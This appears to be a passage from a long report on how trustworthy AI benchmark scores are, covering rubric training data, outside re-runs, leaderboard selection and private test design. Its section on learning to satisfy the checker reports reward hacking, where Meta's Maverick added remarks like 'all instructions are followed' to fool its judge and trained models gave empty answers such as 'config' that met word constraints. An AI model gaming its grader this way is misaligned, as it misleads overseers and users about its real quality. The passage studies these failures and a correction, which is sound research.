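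After one training pass through the tasks, the model did better on all six outside benchmarks that Surge AI tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 5.0% to 25.0% on SWE-Marathon. Surge also found gains on tasks released after training and in harnesses not used in training.

Those last two checks make it unlikely that memorised answers or familiarity with one harness are the main explanations. The model may still have learned what automated tests tend to check, which would help on most coding benchmarks but less in a real project. Its attempts also became 24% to 35% shorter, which would save money for a programmer who pays by the token, even if no benchmark measured length.

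### Skill or familiarity

The argument that models learn a real skill rests on their gains on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. In a third experiment, Surge trained another Qwen model on 363 office tasks that involved no programming. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.7 points, more than Kimi gained from 1,700 coding tasks, although the two models had different starting points. Surge attributes this to better habits, such as keeping the overall goal in view and checking work before finishing. After training, the model ran tests earlier and more often. SWE-Bench Pro is scored by running code instead of using a judge, so familiarity with a rubric can't easily explain the improvement.

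But the instruction-following tests share a style of grading. In Surge's experiment, GPT-5-mini graded the training answers, and o3-mini, also from OpenAI, graded the answers on AdvancedIF. A model that learned what one OpenAI judge accepts could have an advantage with another.

Surge also had a commercial interest in all of these results. Between May and November 2026, it published six posts about training open models on its data, and all six reported gains. On a page selling the data, Surge tells customers "We test our own data" and directs them to the research. It would have little reason to direct them to a failed experiment. If Surge left out experiments that failed, the published ones give too favourable a picture.

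An outside group could run a better experiment by training one copy of a model on Surge's examples and a control copy, for just as long, on rubric data from an unrelated supplier. People who didn't know which copy they were using could then try both on their own work. If both copies improved equally on MultiChallenge, the gain would come from this kind of training in general, not from Surge's data in particular. If Surge's copy did better on the benchmarks but users saw no difference, it would probably have learned the test format. If users clearly preferred Surge's copy, that would be good evidence that it had learned a useful skill.

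### Learning to satisfy the checker

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. Meta ran into it early in its rubric training, when Maverick started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. He et al. responded by training a more reliable judge and adding two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against unfinished answers.

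Self-praise doesn't affect a program that counts words, but the program will pass an answer with almost no content, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4" showed. In October 2026 Yoon and colleagues tested whether training makes such answers more common. They trained three small open models on 95,373 prompts that IFBench's builders had released, rewarding each answer by the share of constraints it met. They trained two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then ran IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it dealt with the underlying request.

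| Average over the five set-ups | Constraint score on IFBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| After standard training | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| After training with the researchers' correction | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Standard training raised the constraint score by 18 points but made the answers much worse. In one example, a user asked what a piece of code does and wanted no word repeated more than five times. The original model gave a clear explanation within that limit. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also met the limit. Average quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts that the models had already passed before training.

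Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and standard training made answers shorter, so the quality ratings may exaggerate the decline. No human readers checked the ratings. But tests with more detailed criteria also suggest a decline. Across three other instruction-following benchmarks, including part of AdvancedIF, standard training improved only 14 of 45 results. It did help the larger Qwen model on AdvancedIF when that model reasoned before answering.

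Ai2's released OLMo 3 models suggest that the problem extends beyond this experiment. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of these models, each before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also included other kinds of tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

The researchers' correction, called CALIF, adds a rough check on whether an answer still fits the request. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF then calculates how probable each answer is under the original model when it sees only the request. The answer with constraints usually has the lower probability and sets a lower limit, *ℓ*<sub>0</sub>, while the unconstrained answer sets an upper limit, *ℓ*<sub>1</sub>. If *v* is the share of constraints that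 a new answer meets and *ℓ* is its average log-probability per token, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer like "config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it falls below the lower limit and gets no bonus. The upper limit is there because training a model to maximize probability can also make its answers worse. When the researchers simply gave higher rewards to more probable answers, one model began repeating itself. Its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

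With both limits in place, quality stayed at about its original level, and the models improved on 40 of the 45 results from other benchmarks. But their IFBench scores were about ten points lower than after standard training. A developer that cares most about its IFBench ranking therefore has a reason not to use the correction.

Coding models can also pick up unwanted habits. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's new coding model scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro after much more reinforcement learning. The model also overthought problems and checked its work excessively. Users would notice both, but SWE-Bench Pro only checks whether the final code passes the tests.

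### An accusation in South Korea's national contest

Outsiders rarely see how a developer trained its model, so accusations of training toward a test often rest on a mismatch between scores and other impressions of the model. South Korea's government used Artificial Analysis's overall index in a contest to support domestic AI models. Motif Technologies' Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, the highest in the second round, but was eliminated after the overall evaluation. The result led to accusations of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model's training to raise benchmark scores instead of general ability, according to 서's *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24.

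The article includes no evidence about Motif's training data and no reply from the company. Motif 3's elimination is weak evidence by itself, because the evaluation covered more than the index and the judges may have valued other things.

The index's scores can also differ from people's impressions when nobody has accused the developer of tuning. 서 reports that the index gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, though many people saw Astra as a large improvement, particularly on long tasks with tools. Some of the loudest praise came from OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use. A fairer test of the accusation against Motif would compare its model with the other entrants on new, private tasks of the same kinds. If Motif 3 lost its lead there, the suspicion would be much better founded.

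## How published scores compare with outside re-runs

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, but they can often run the same benchmark. A similar score shows that the developer's figure is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out training on the test questions, since a model that has memorised the answers will do well whoever runs it. A very different score could have many causes, from a dishonest report to a shorter time limit.

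### Which results companies publish

A re-run can only check a published score, and developers choose which scores to publish. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in 2025 release announcements. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. Someone comparing two new models from different companies will often find few tests that both reported.

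Some of this variety is harmless. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new that year, so other developers had little time to adopt them, and a test of audio understanding doesn't apply to a model that only reads text. The count also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers may report more results. But when no particular test is expected, a developer can leave out the ones its model did badly on without the omission standing out.

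Developers also keep using tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research lab FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 announcements came after the report.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also be selective within a single benchmark, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best score. Suppose it tests *k* equally good versions, and chance gives each score an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. On average, the best score will exceed the versions' true level by

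$$\text{gain} = c_k \, s$$

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27. The developer gains this much without improving the model at all.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at Cohere Labs, accused the public voting site Arena of favoring a few large companies. According to PYMNTS's *AI Benchmarks*, the study found that Arena let these companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test dozens of versions of their models privately and show only the best one. Meta tested at least 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated that showing only the best version inflated scores by more than 100 points, enough to turn an even match into a 64% win rate. Cohere had an interest in the result because it sells models that compete on the same leaderboard.

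Luck alone would probably produce a gain much smaller than 100 points. If each version received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its rating would be about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would gain about 13 points. Luck would add 100 points only if each version had received about 50 votes. A gain that large therefore requires real differences between the versions, such as some suiting voters' tastes better than others.

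Arena made a similar point in its reply, comparing the study's reasoning to calling the basketball player Steph Curry's shooting record unfair because he was the best of many players with the same underlying ability. It also said that developers who submitted fewer models hadn't been treated unfairly, because every developer was free to submit more. The Curry comparison is a good answer to the claim that the gain was mostly luck. The argument about submissions is weaker, because a company with the money to train 27 versions has a better chance of finding one that voters like.

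Differences between versions can also make a score misleading if the company tests one version and releases another. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta had earned the rating with an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd. Meta had labelled the score as experimental, but most readers would have assumed that it described the model they could download. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy was not what it expected from developers, and changed the rules.

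### Epoch AI's check of GPQA Diamond

The evidence is more favourable to developers on a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with its own runs of the same models. It used the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
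| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

All eight differences fall within Epoch AI's margin of error. Mistral hadn't published its own score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers. Six of them were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven were higher by 1.1 points on average. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

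Epoch AI's statistical test could easily miss a small exaggeration. Its standard errors of two to three points are about what one would expect from drawing 198 questions at random from a larger pool. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so that source of error largely cancels out when their scores are compared. A consistent difference of two points might therefore be real even though it is not statistically significant in the test.

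Even so, the differences between published scores and outside re-runs are too small to matter to most buyers. Llama 4 Maverick's published GPQA score, for example, was within three points of Epoch AI's, even though its Arena rating belonged to a different version of the model. This check provides little evidence about agentic tests, where whoever runs the model has many more choices to make.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different score

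Published scores and outside re-runs often use different prompts. Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond and found that they word the instructions differently. Only two tell the model to think step by step. Their default temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranges from 0 to 1. For recent models, these choices make little difference on multiple-choice questions.

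The evaluator then has to decide how many attempts to count. A developer may ask a model the same question five times and submit the most common answer. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each independent attempt, most of its five answers will be correct about 68% of the time. Both numbers are accurate, but a customer who asks once has only a 60% chance of getting the correct answer. Epoch AI found no sign that developers had inflated their GPQA scores this way.

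On agentic tests, the harness matters more than either of these. Changing only the harness moved Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores for GPT-5 by up to 11 points. The best published score on that benchmark rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it, so a change of harness could affect a score as much as about a year of progress at that rate. Epoch AI says a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but measuring the most a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. However, tuning the harness separately for each model risks tuning it to the test.

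Some runs leave out tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

Scores also differ because evaluators set different computing budgets. A model given more reasoning time, more steps or retries after a failure usually scores higher and costs more to run. Two evaluators can use the same model and harness and still report different scores because one stopped the agent after an hour.

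Finally, the evaluator has to reach the model over the internet, often through a company that hosts other developers' models. When Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts, the scores differed for every model it tested. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and Epoch AI counted those rejections as wrong answers for this experiment. One host ignored the reasoning effort setting, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high.

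These faults affected new models more than established ones, and demand for outside scores is greatest in the days after a release. The faults also mostly lower scores, so an outside score below the developer's may mean that the developer exaggerated or that the outsider had a worse connection to the model.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest gap between a published score and an outside re-run was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model it released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the same day, reporting a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000.

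ARC Prize obtained both scores itself. It got the higher one using an adapter for OpenAI's own system, as EconoTimes (2026) reported, and the lower one using its standard harness, in which a model can carry forward notes that it selects. The model was already running at maximum effort, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain the 37-point gap.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued for its own set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with two changes. The first let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, condensed a long history so that the model could keep working. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

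OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since a person playing a puzzle game remembers what they have already tried. Customers whose software uses the same settings will also get a model that performs more like the one that scored 99.9%. But that score can't be compared with a rival's score from the standard harness, because the rival might also improve with a harness designed for it. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness made the difference between the two scores, but the model still solved the puzzles.

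### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has several of these problems, as well as a financial conflict of interest. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024 with hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored more than 25%.

On the same day, Epoch AI revealed in an updated version of its paper that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. It later emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had prevented the organisation from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the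 problems.

Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power, or might have tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used. The models also differed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the public one had been tuned for use in products, and an OpenAI employee said it had been optimised for speed and everyday tasks. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, from a run with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's.

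None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have trained on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did. If it had, the public model would probably have scored well on them too, unless OpenAI had trained only the December version. The launch still misled readers about what they could use, because the 25% figure, which got most of the attention, described a system that OpenAI never sold.

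The case also affects how much readers can rely on Epoch AI. The organisation hid a commercial tie from its own contributors because it had signed a contract requiring it to. It then published a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for the test. Its later figures deserve trust mainly because it publishes its methods and most of its transcripts, so others can check the figures.

### How many scores anyone could repeat

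Checks like Epoch AI's are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

When only one party reported a score, it was not usually the developer. Many public leaderboards test thousands of open models that nobody else has tested. Reporting by developers alone was most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. Agentic scores also depend most on the harness, so they most need an outside check but are less likely to get one.

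Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which may partly explain why this result looks much worse than Epoch AI's results for GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI repeatedly ran one model on that benchmark, its average scores spanned about six points. Reuel and colleagues also don't report how often the developer's score was higher, so their figure doesn't show whether developers exaggerate their results.

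Most results come with too little information to settle such a disagreement. In the same collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on answer length from 95.6%. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing details may be in footnotes or appendices that the researchers' software didn't collect, so the true figures are probably a little better.

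A smaller study, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), began with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different harnesses, one of which had since changed. After an afternoon of reading both reports, the researchers still couldn't tell which to cite.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models. One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages are not very reliable. But the lack of cost figures doesn't depend on the auditor's judgment, and without them readers can't tell whether a score came from one attempt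 or a thousand.

The date of a run can also matter, because companies that offer a model over the internet sometimes update it without changing its name. An outsider who repeats every published setting six months later may be testing a different model.

### One correct answer or several

A model's average score can also stay about the same from run to run while its individual answers change. If a model answers each question correctly nine times out of ten, it will score about 90% on every run but miss different questions each time.

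If attempts are independent, a model that answers a given question correctly 90% of the time will get it right five times in a row only about 59% of the time. A model that is right 97% of the time will do so about 86% of the time.

The job determines whether the single-try or the five-in-a-row figure is more useful. Someone who reads every answer before using it can tolerate an occasional mistake. A company that has a model read thousands of forms a day without supervision needs to know how often the model fails on a form it handled correctly the day before.

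### Whether rankings hold up better

A shorter time limit or a harsher grader may lower every model's score without changing the order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks stable rankings are why benchmarks have been useful at all. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* discusses ImageNet, the image-recognition test that drove much of the field's progress in the 2010s. Models' accuracy changed from one set of images to another, even when the sets were similar, but their ranking stayed much the same. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot and trained the main models on it from scratch, the ranking was again the same.

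Hardt argues that language models have lost this stability for two reasons, one of which is that each developer now trains on its own data, whereas researchers trained all the ImageNet models on the same data. A weaker model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before the test, so that differences in preparation matter less, but companies with closed models would have to cooperate.

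The second reason is that many rankings now combine several tests. Suppose an index ranks models by their average position on five tests. Model A beats model B on three of them and B beats A on the other two, so A comes first. If a weak model is then added that finishes last on the three tests A won but between B and A on the other two, A drops from second to third on those two tests. B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

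Different benchmarks still agree to a considerable extent. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation would put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The figure probably overstates how well benchmarks agree about current models. Some of Epoch AI's data goes back to GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above that. Two benchmarks can agree on these easy comparisons and still disagree about the models a buyer is considering. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as five shared models.

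Disagreement is easy to find when the models are closer together. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, two tests of whether agents can make software run faster. Eight entries appear on both leaderboards, which order nine of the 28 possible pairs differently. One GPT-5 entry's rank differs by five places. The researchers then rescored each test's existing results using the other's scoring rule. This explained some of the disagreement, but one of the two changes made the rankings agree even less. As with the writing tests, two benchmarks that appear to measure the same skill can rank models differently.

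Agentic rankings are still more dependable than agentic scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures the difference on nine benchmarks from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using a statistical method called generalizability theory. In a simplified version, test conditions such as the choice of harness can have two effects. They can move all the models up or down together, with variance *σ*<sub>c</sub>², or they can change the models' positions relative to each other, with variance *σ*<sub>r</sub>². If real differences between models have variance *σ*<sub>m</sub>², the reliability of the ranking and of the scores is

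$$R_{\text{ranking}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_r^2} \qquad R_{\text{score}} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

The reliability of the ranking and the reliability of the scores both run from 0 to 1, and the second can never exceed the first. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for real differences between models, 2 points for shifts in their relative positions and 10 points for shifts that affect every model. The ranking would have a reliability of 0.86 and the scores only 0.19. A reader could be fairly confident about which model was better but have almost no idea what either would score under different conditions.

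As in this example, the reliability of the scores stayed near zero on several of the nine benchmarks, even as more tasks made the ranking more reliable. The paper concludes that the data can't support any reliable absolute score. A claim that an agent "completes 60% of tasks" is therefore much harder to defend than a claim that it completes more than its rival. A reliable ranking may still be wrong if all the tests behind it share a bias.

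### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra and the Artificial Analysis index

Outside evaluators make debatable choices too. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* gave Astra 61 points on its overall index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had called Astra a new generation of intelligence. 서 reports that Astra tied for fifth among 202 models, and quotes a Reddit user who doubted the index because of the equal scores.

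The totals were equal, but individual results changed substantially in both directions. Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, and the rate at which it made up answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. But it lost about 80 rating points on GDPval-AA and two or three percentage points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. It also used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol for coding, though the main index doesn't include efficiency.

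A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index, in which Astra was four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had changed, but the new version added two tests: AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work on which Astra was about 85 rating points ahead, and Surge AI's GDP.pdf, on which Astra led 33.2% to 28.2%. It also dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it.

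The timing could suggest that Artificial Analysis adjusted its index to produce the expected answer. The company says it had planned the changes for months and delayed them to keep the index stable during several launches. The details mostly support this account. The update doubled the weight of private, held-out material to 40%, which makes the index harder to game, and it left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in first place. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have released the update that day if Astra had scored higher the day before.

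Results from other evaluators were mixed. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Vals AI, like Artificial Analysis, saw no major advance. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

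The evaluators' results are therefore less contradictory than their headlines. Astra was clearly better than its predecessor at mathematics and long office projects, and slightly worse at some other tasks. Its overall gain is zero or four points depending on how much each skill counts, and there is no correct set of weights. A company that wants a model for customer support should care more about Astra's small loss on the customer support test than about either total.

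The weights also keep changing. By late October, Lambert (2026) was writing about version 5 of the index in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. Scores of 61 from two different versions can't be compared, even if the same firm ran both.

Version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index also bases part of its score on GDP.pdf, a benchmark built by Surge, which sells training data. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, so developers couldn't choose their own settings. But Surge wrote the tasks and rubrics, so developers that buy similar training data from it could gain an advantage. The test has only 100 documents, so Astra's five-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is within the margin of error.

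## What makes a company's benchmark checkable

Having an outside firm run a benchmark, as Artificial Analysis does with GDP.pdf, protects only one part of it. Other safeguards also leave gaps, so a company can adopt several and still miss the most serious fault.

### What each safeguard catches

Published methods help readers notice when two scores aren't comparable. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged five attempts per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and five again for Opus 4.7. It also ran Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, after running Opus 4.5 with it off. Because Anthropic disclosed these changes, a careful reader can tell that better models may not explain the whole rise in its scores. But a full description of the method doesn't show whether the tasks are fair. SWE-bench Verified was well documented, yet companies used it for 18 months before OpenAI reported how many of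 its tests were faulty.

Having an outsider run the test takes settings, retries and time limits out of the company's hands, but it does nothing about memorised answers.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model did on each task, can reveal how it failed or cheated. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using a model to check τ-bench transcripts for broken rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a pass rate would not have shown. Transcripts can't reveal what happened before the test, such as training on the tasks. They also contain the tasks, so publishing every transcript would make the benchmark public.

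Repeated runs show how much of a score is luck. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models five times on each task, and warn that two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails at refunds, a company can have a person handle them, but it can't plan around failures that occur on different tasks each time. Error bars from repeated runs don't reveal a bias that affects every run, such as a judge that always scores longer answers higher.

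Independent audits catch wrong answer keys and unfair tests, as OpenAI's did. Besides distorting the score, a wrong key can make an agent that is confident in a correct answer look overconfident. When the Princeton team removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures. But an audit of individual tasks won't show whether those tasks represent the job that the benchmark claims to test.

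A retirement date limits how long tasks have to leak into training data or become too easy. But the replacement tasks may be harder or easier, so the builder has to run some of the same models on both sets before anyone can compare old and new scores. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose automatically discarding a benchmark result if its contamination score reaches 0.40. They have not yet tested the framework in practice, and a result with a contamination score just below 0.40 would still count.

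### Public tasks and private tasks

Some of these safeguards conflict. Publishing the tasks let outsiders find the errors in Sierra's τ-bench, but it also let models memorise solutions from SWE-bench.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise. They would keep a benchmark's questions and answers private but publish its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

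The SAT, the American university entrance exam, works roughly this way. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST does something similar for face recognition. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the companies have never seen and publishes the error rates.

The proposal is less clear about scoring. Truong and colleagues count the rule for combining results as private content, but they also call for public scoring methods. Secrecy has an advantage. In an economic model they cite, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, so the people being assessed have to work on everything. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't interpret the result, since the same refund letters could score 80% or 0%. A builder could get most of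 the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing the possible rules in advance, choosing one at random after the models have answered, and announcing which it used.

Private questions are also harder to protect from AI companies than from students. A student remembers only a few questions, but testing a closed model means sending every question to its developer's servers, which could store them. Scale AI tries to reduce this risk on its private leaderboards by excluding models that may already have seen the prompts. Anyone testing an open model can avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers.

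The main objection to private tests is that they give the builder too much power. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the builder alone decides who can take the test, when to change the tasks and how to score them. Truong and colleagues also worry that Scale AI's customers could gain an advantage from training data that resembles the company's private tests.

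Publishing the design doesn't fully answer this objection. Scale AI described SWE-bench Pro's design in detail, including the steps it took to make the tasks fair, but about 30% of the public tasks were still faulty. Auditors found the faults by reading the tasks. Their counts don't cover the 858 held-out tasks, which may have the same problems.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest a way to check private tasks without revealing them all. Before the test, the builder publishes a hash of each task and its answer, a short code that changes if the text changes. Afterwards, the builder reveals a random selection of them, and outsiders recompute those hashes to confirm that nobody changed the tasks or answers.

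Even a small random sample of tasks can expose a bad benchmark. Suppose outsiders read 10 tasks drawn at random from 100. If 30 of the 100 are faulty, there is about a 98% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If only five are faulty, the chance is about 42%. Outsiders still have to recognise the fault, which took OpenAI's engineers considerable work.

### What disclosure achieves

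Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, published an unusually frank account of its private benchmark in September 2026. The paper, *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), tests eleven systems from other companies on 128 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases.

All three authors work for Iterate.ai. They left the company's products out of the results but write that their conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated by design". Iterate.ai had developed the tasks while testing its own systems, so the tasks may suit products that work in a similar way. The company paid the whole measured cost of running the models, $245.99, and accepted no credits or early access from the models' developers. It gave those developers no chance to respond before publication.

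The paper is equally open about the weaknesses of the results. Four of the seven groups of tasks no longer separate the best systems. Each system ran only once, and the top two were 0.97 points apart, but the interval around that difference was 6.4 points wide. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore report groups of systems instead of exact ranks. They had also used up the reserve of unseen tasks that could have confirmed their findings, and they accept that readers cannot disprove results from private data.

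These disclosures help readers see where to look for bias and which conclusions to avoid, but they don't let anyone check an answer key. If 20 of the 128 keys were wrong, the paper would read the same. Readers may also trust the scores more than they should because the company has been honest about their limits.

Disclosure still has some practical value. Companies have a reason to be accurate about funding, because a false statement can damage them if someone exposes it. Early disclosure also helps readers. If Epoch AI had named OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder at the start, readers could have asked, before OpenAI announced o3's score, who had access to the problems. Surge could help its readers in the same way by listing its customers beside its leaderboards.

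Stenstrom and colleagues also plan to release their testing procedure, and they suggest that the best next step is to use it on someone else's public tasks. That would make their method more credible than any further disclosure about the private tasks would.

### Five benchmarks compared

The table compares five of the benchmarks covered earlier on the same questions. Surge publishes an interval with each Hemingway-bench rating. The other margins of error are the largest that chance would produce at the 95% level, calculated from the number of tasks behind the main published scores.

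| Benchmark | Who paid | Who graded | Public tasks | Outside checks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | Experts in each occupation | 220 of 1,320 | Artificial Analysis reruns the public tasks with its own harness and model judges | 7 points |
| AdvancedIF | Meta | An OpenAI model | Outside researchers have reused the prompts | Yoon and colleagues ran part of it on other models | 2 points |
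| Hemingway-bench | Surge AI | Professional writers from Surge's platform | A handful of examples | None known | About 21 rating points for the leader |
| ComplexConstraints | Surge AI | A model judge | At least some examples | None known | 11 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | Automated tests | 731 of 1,865 | OpenAI, Datacurve and others audited the tasks | 4 points |

SWE-bench Pro has the most outside checks and the worst record of known faults. The two are connected because auditors can only find faults in tasks they can read. Hemingway-bench's prompts are private, so the lack of known faults in them is weak evidence that they are sound.

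None of the outside checks in the table repeats a company's original result exactly. Artificial Analysis's check of GDPval comes closest, but repeating OpenAI's result would mean paying experts to grade the work again. Repeating the ComplexConstraints result would be much cheaper, since Surge could let Artificial Analysis run that benchmark as it already runs GDP.pdf.

### Proposals for outside testing

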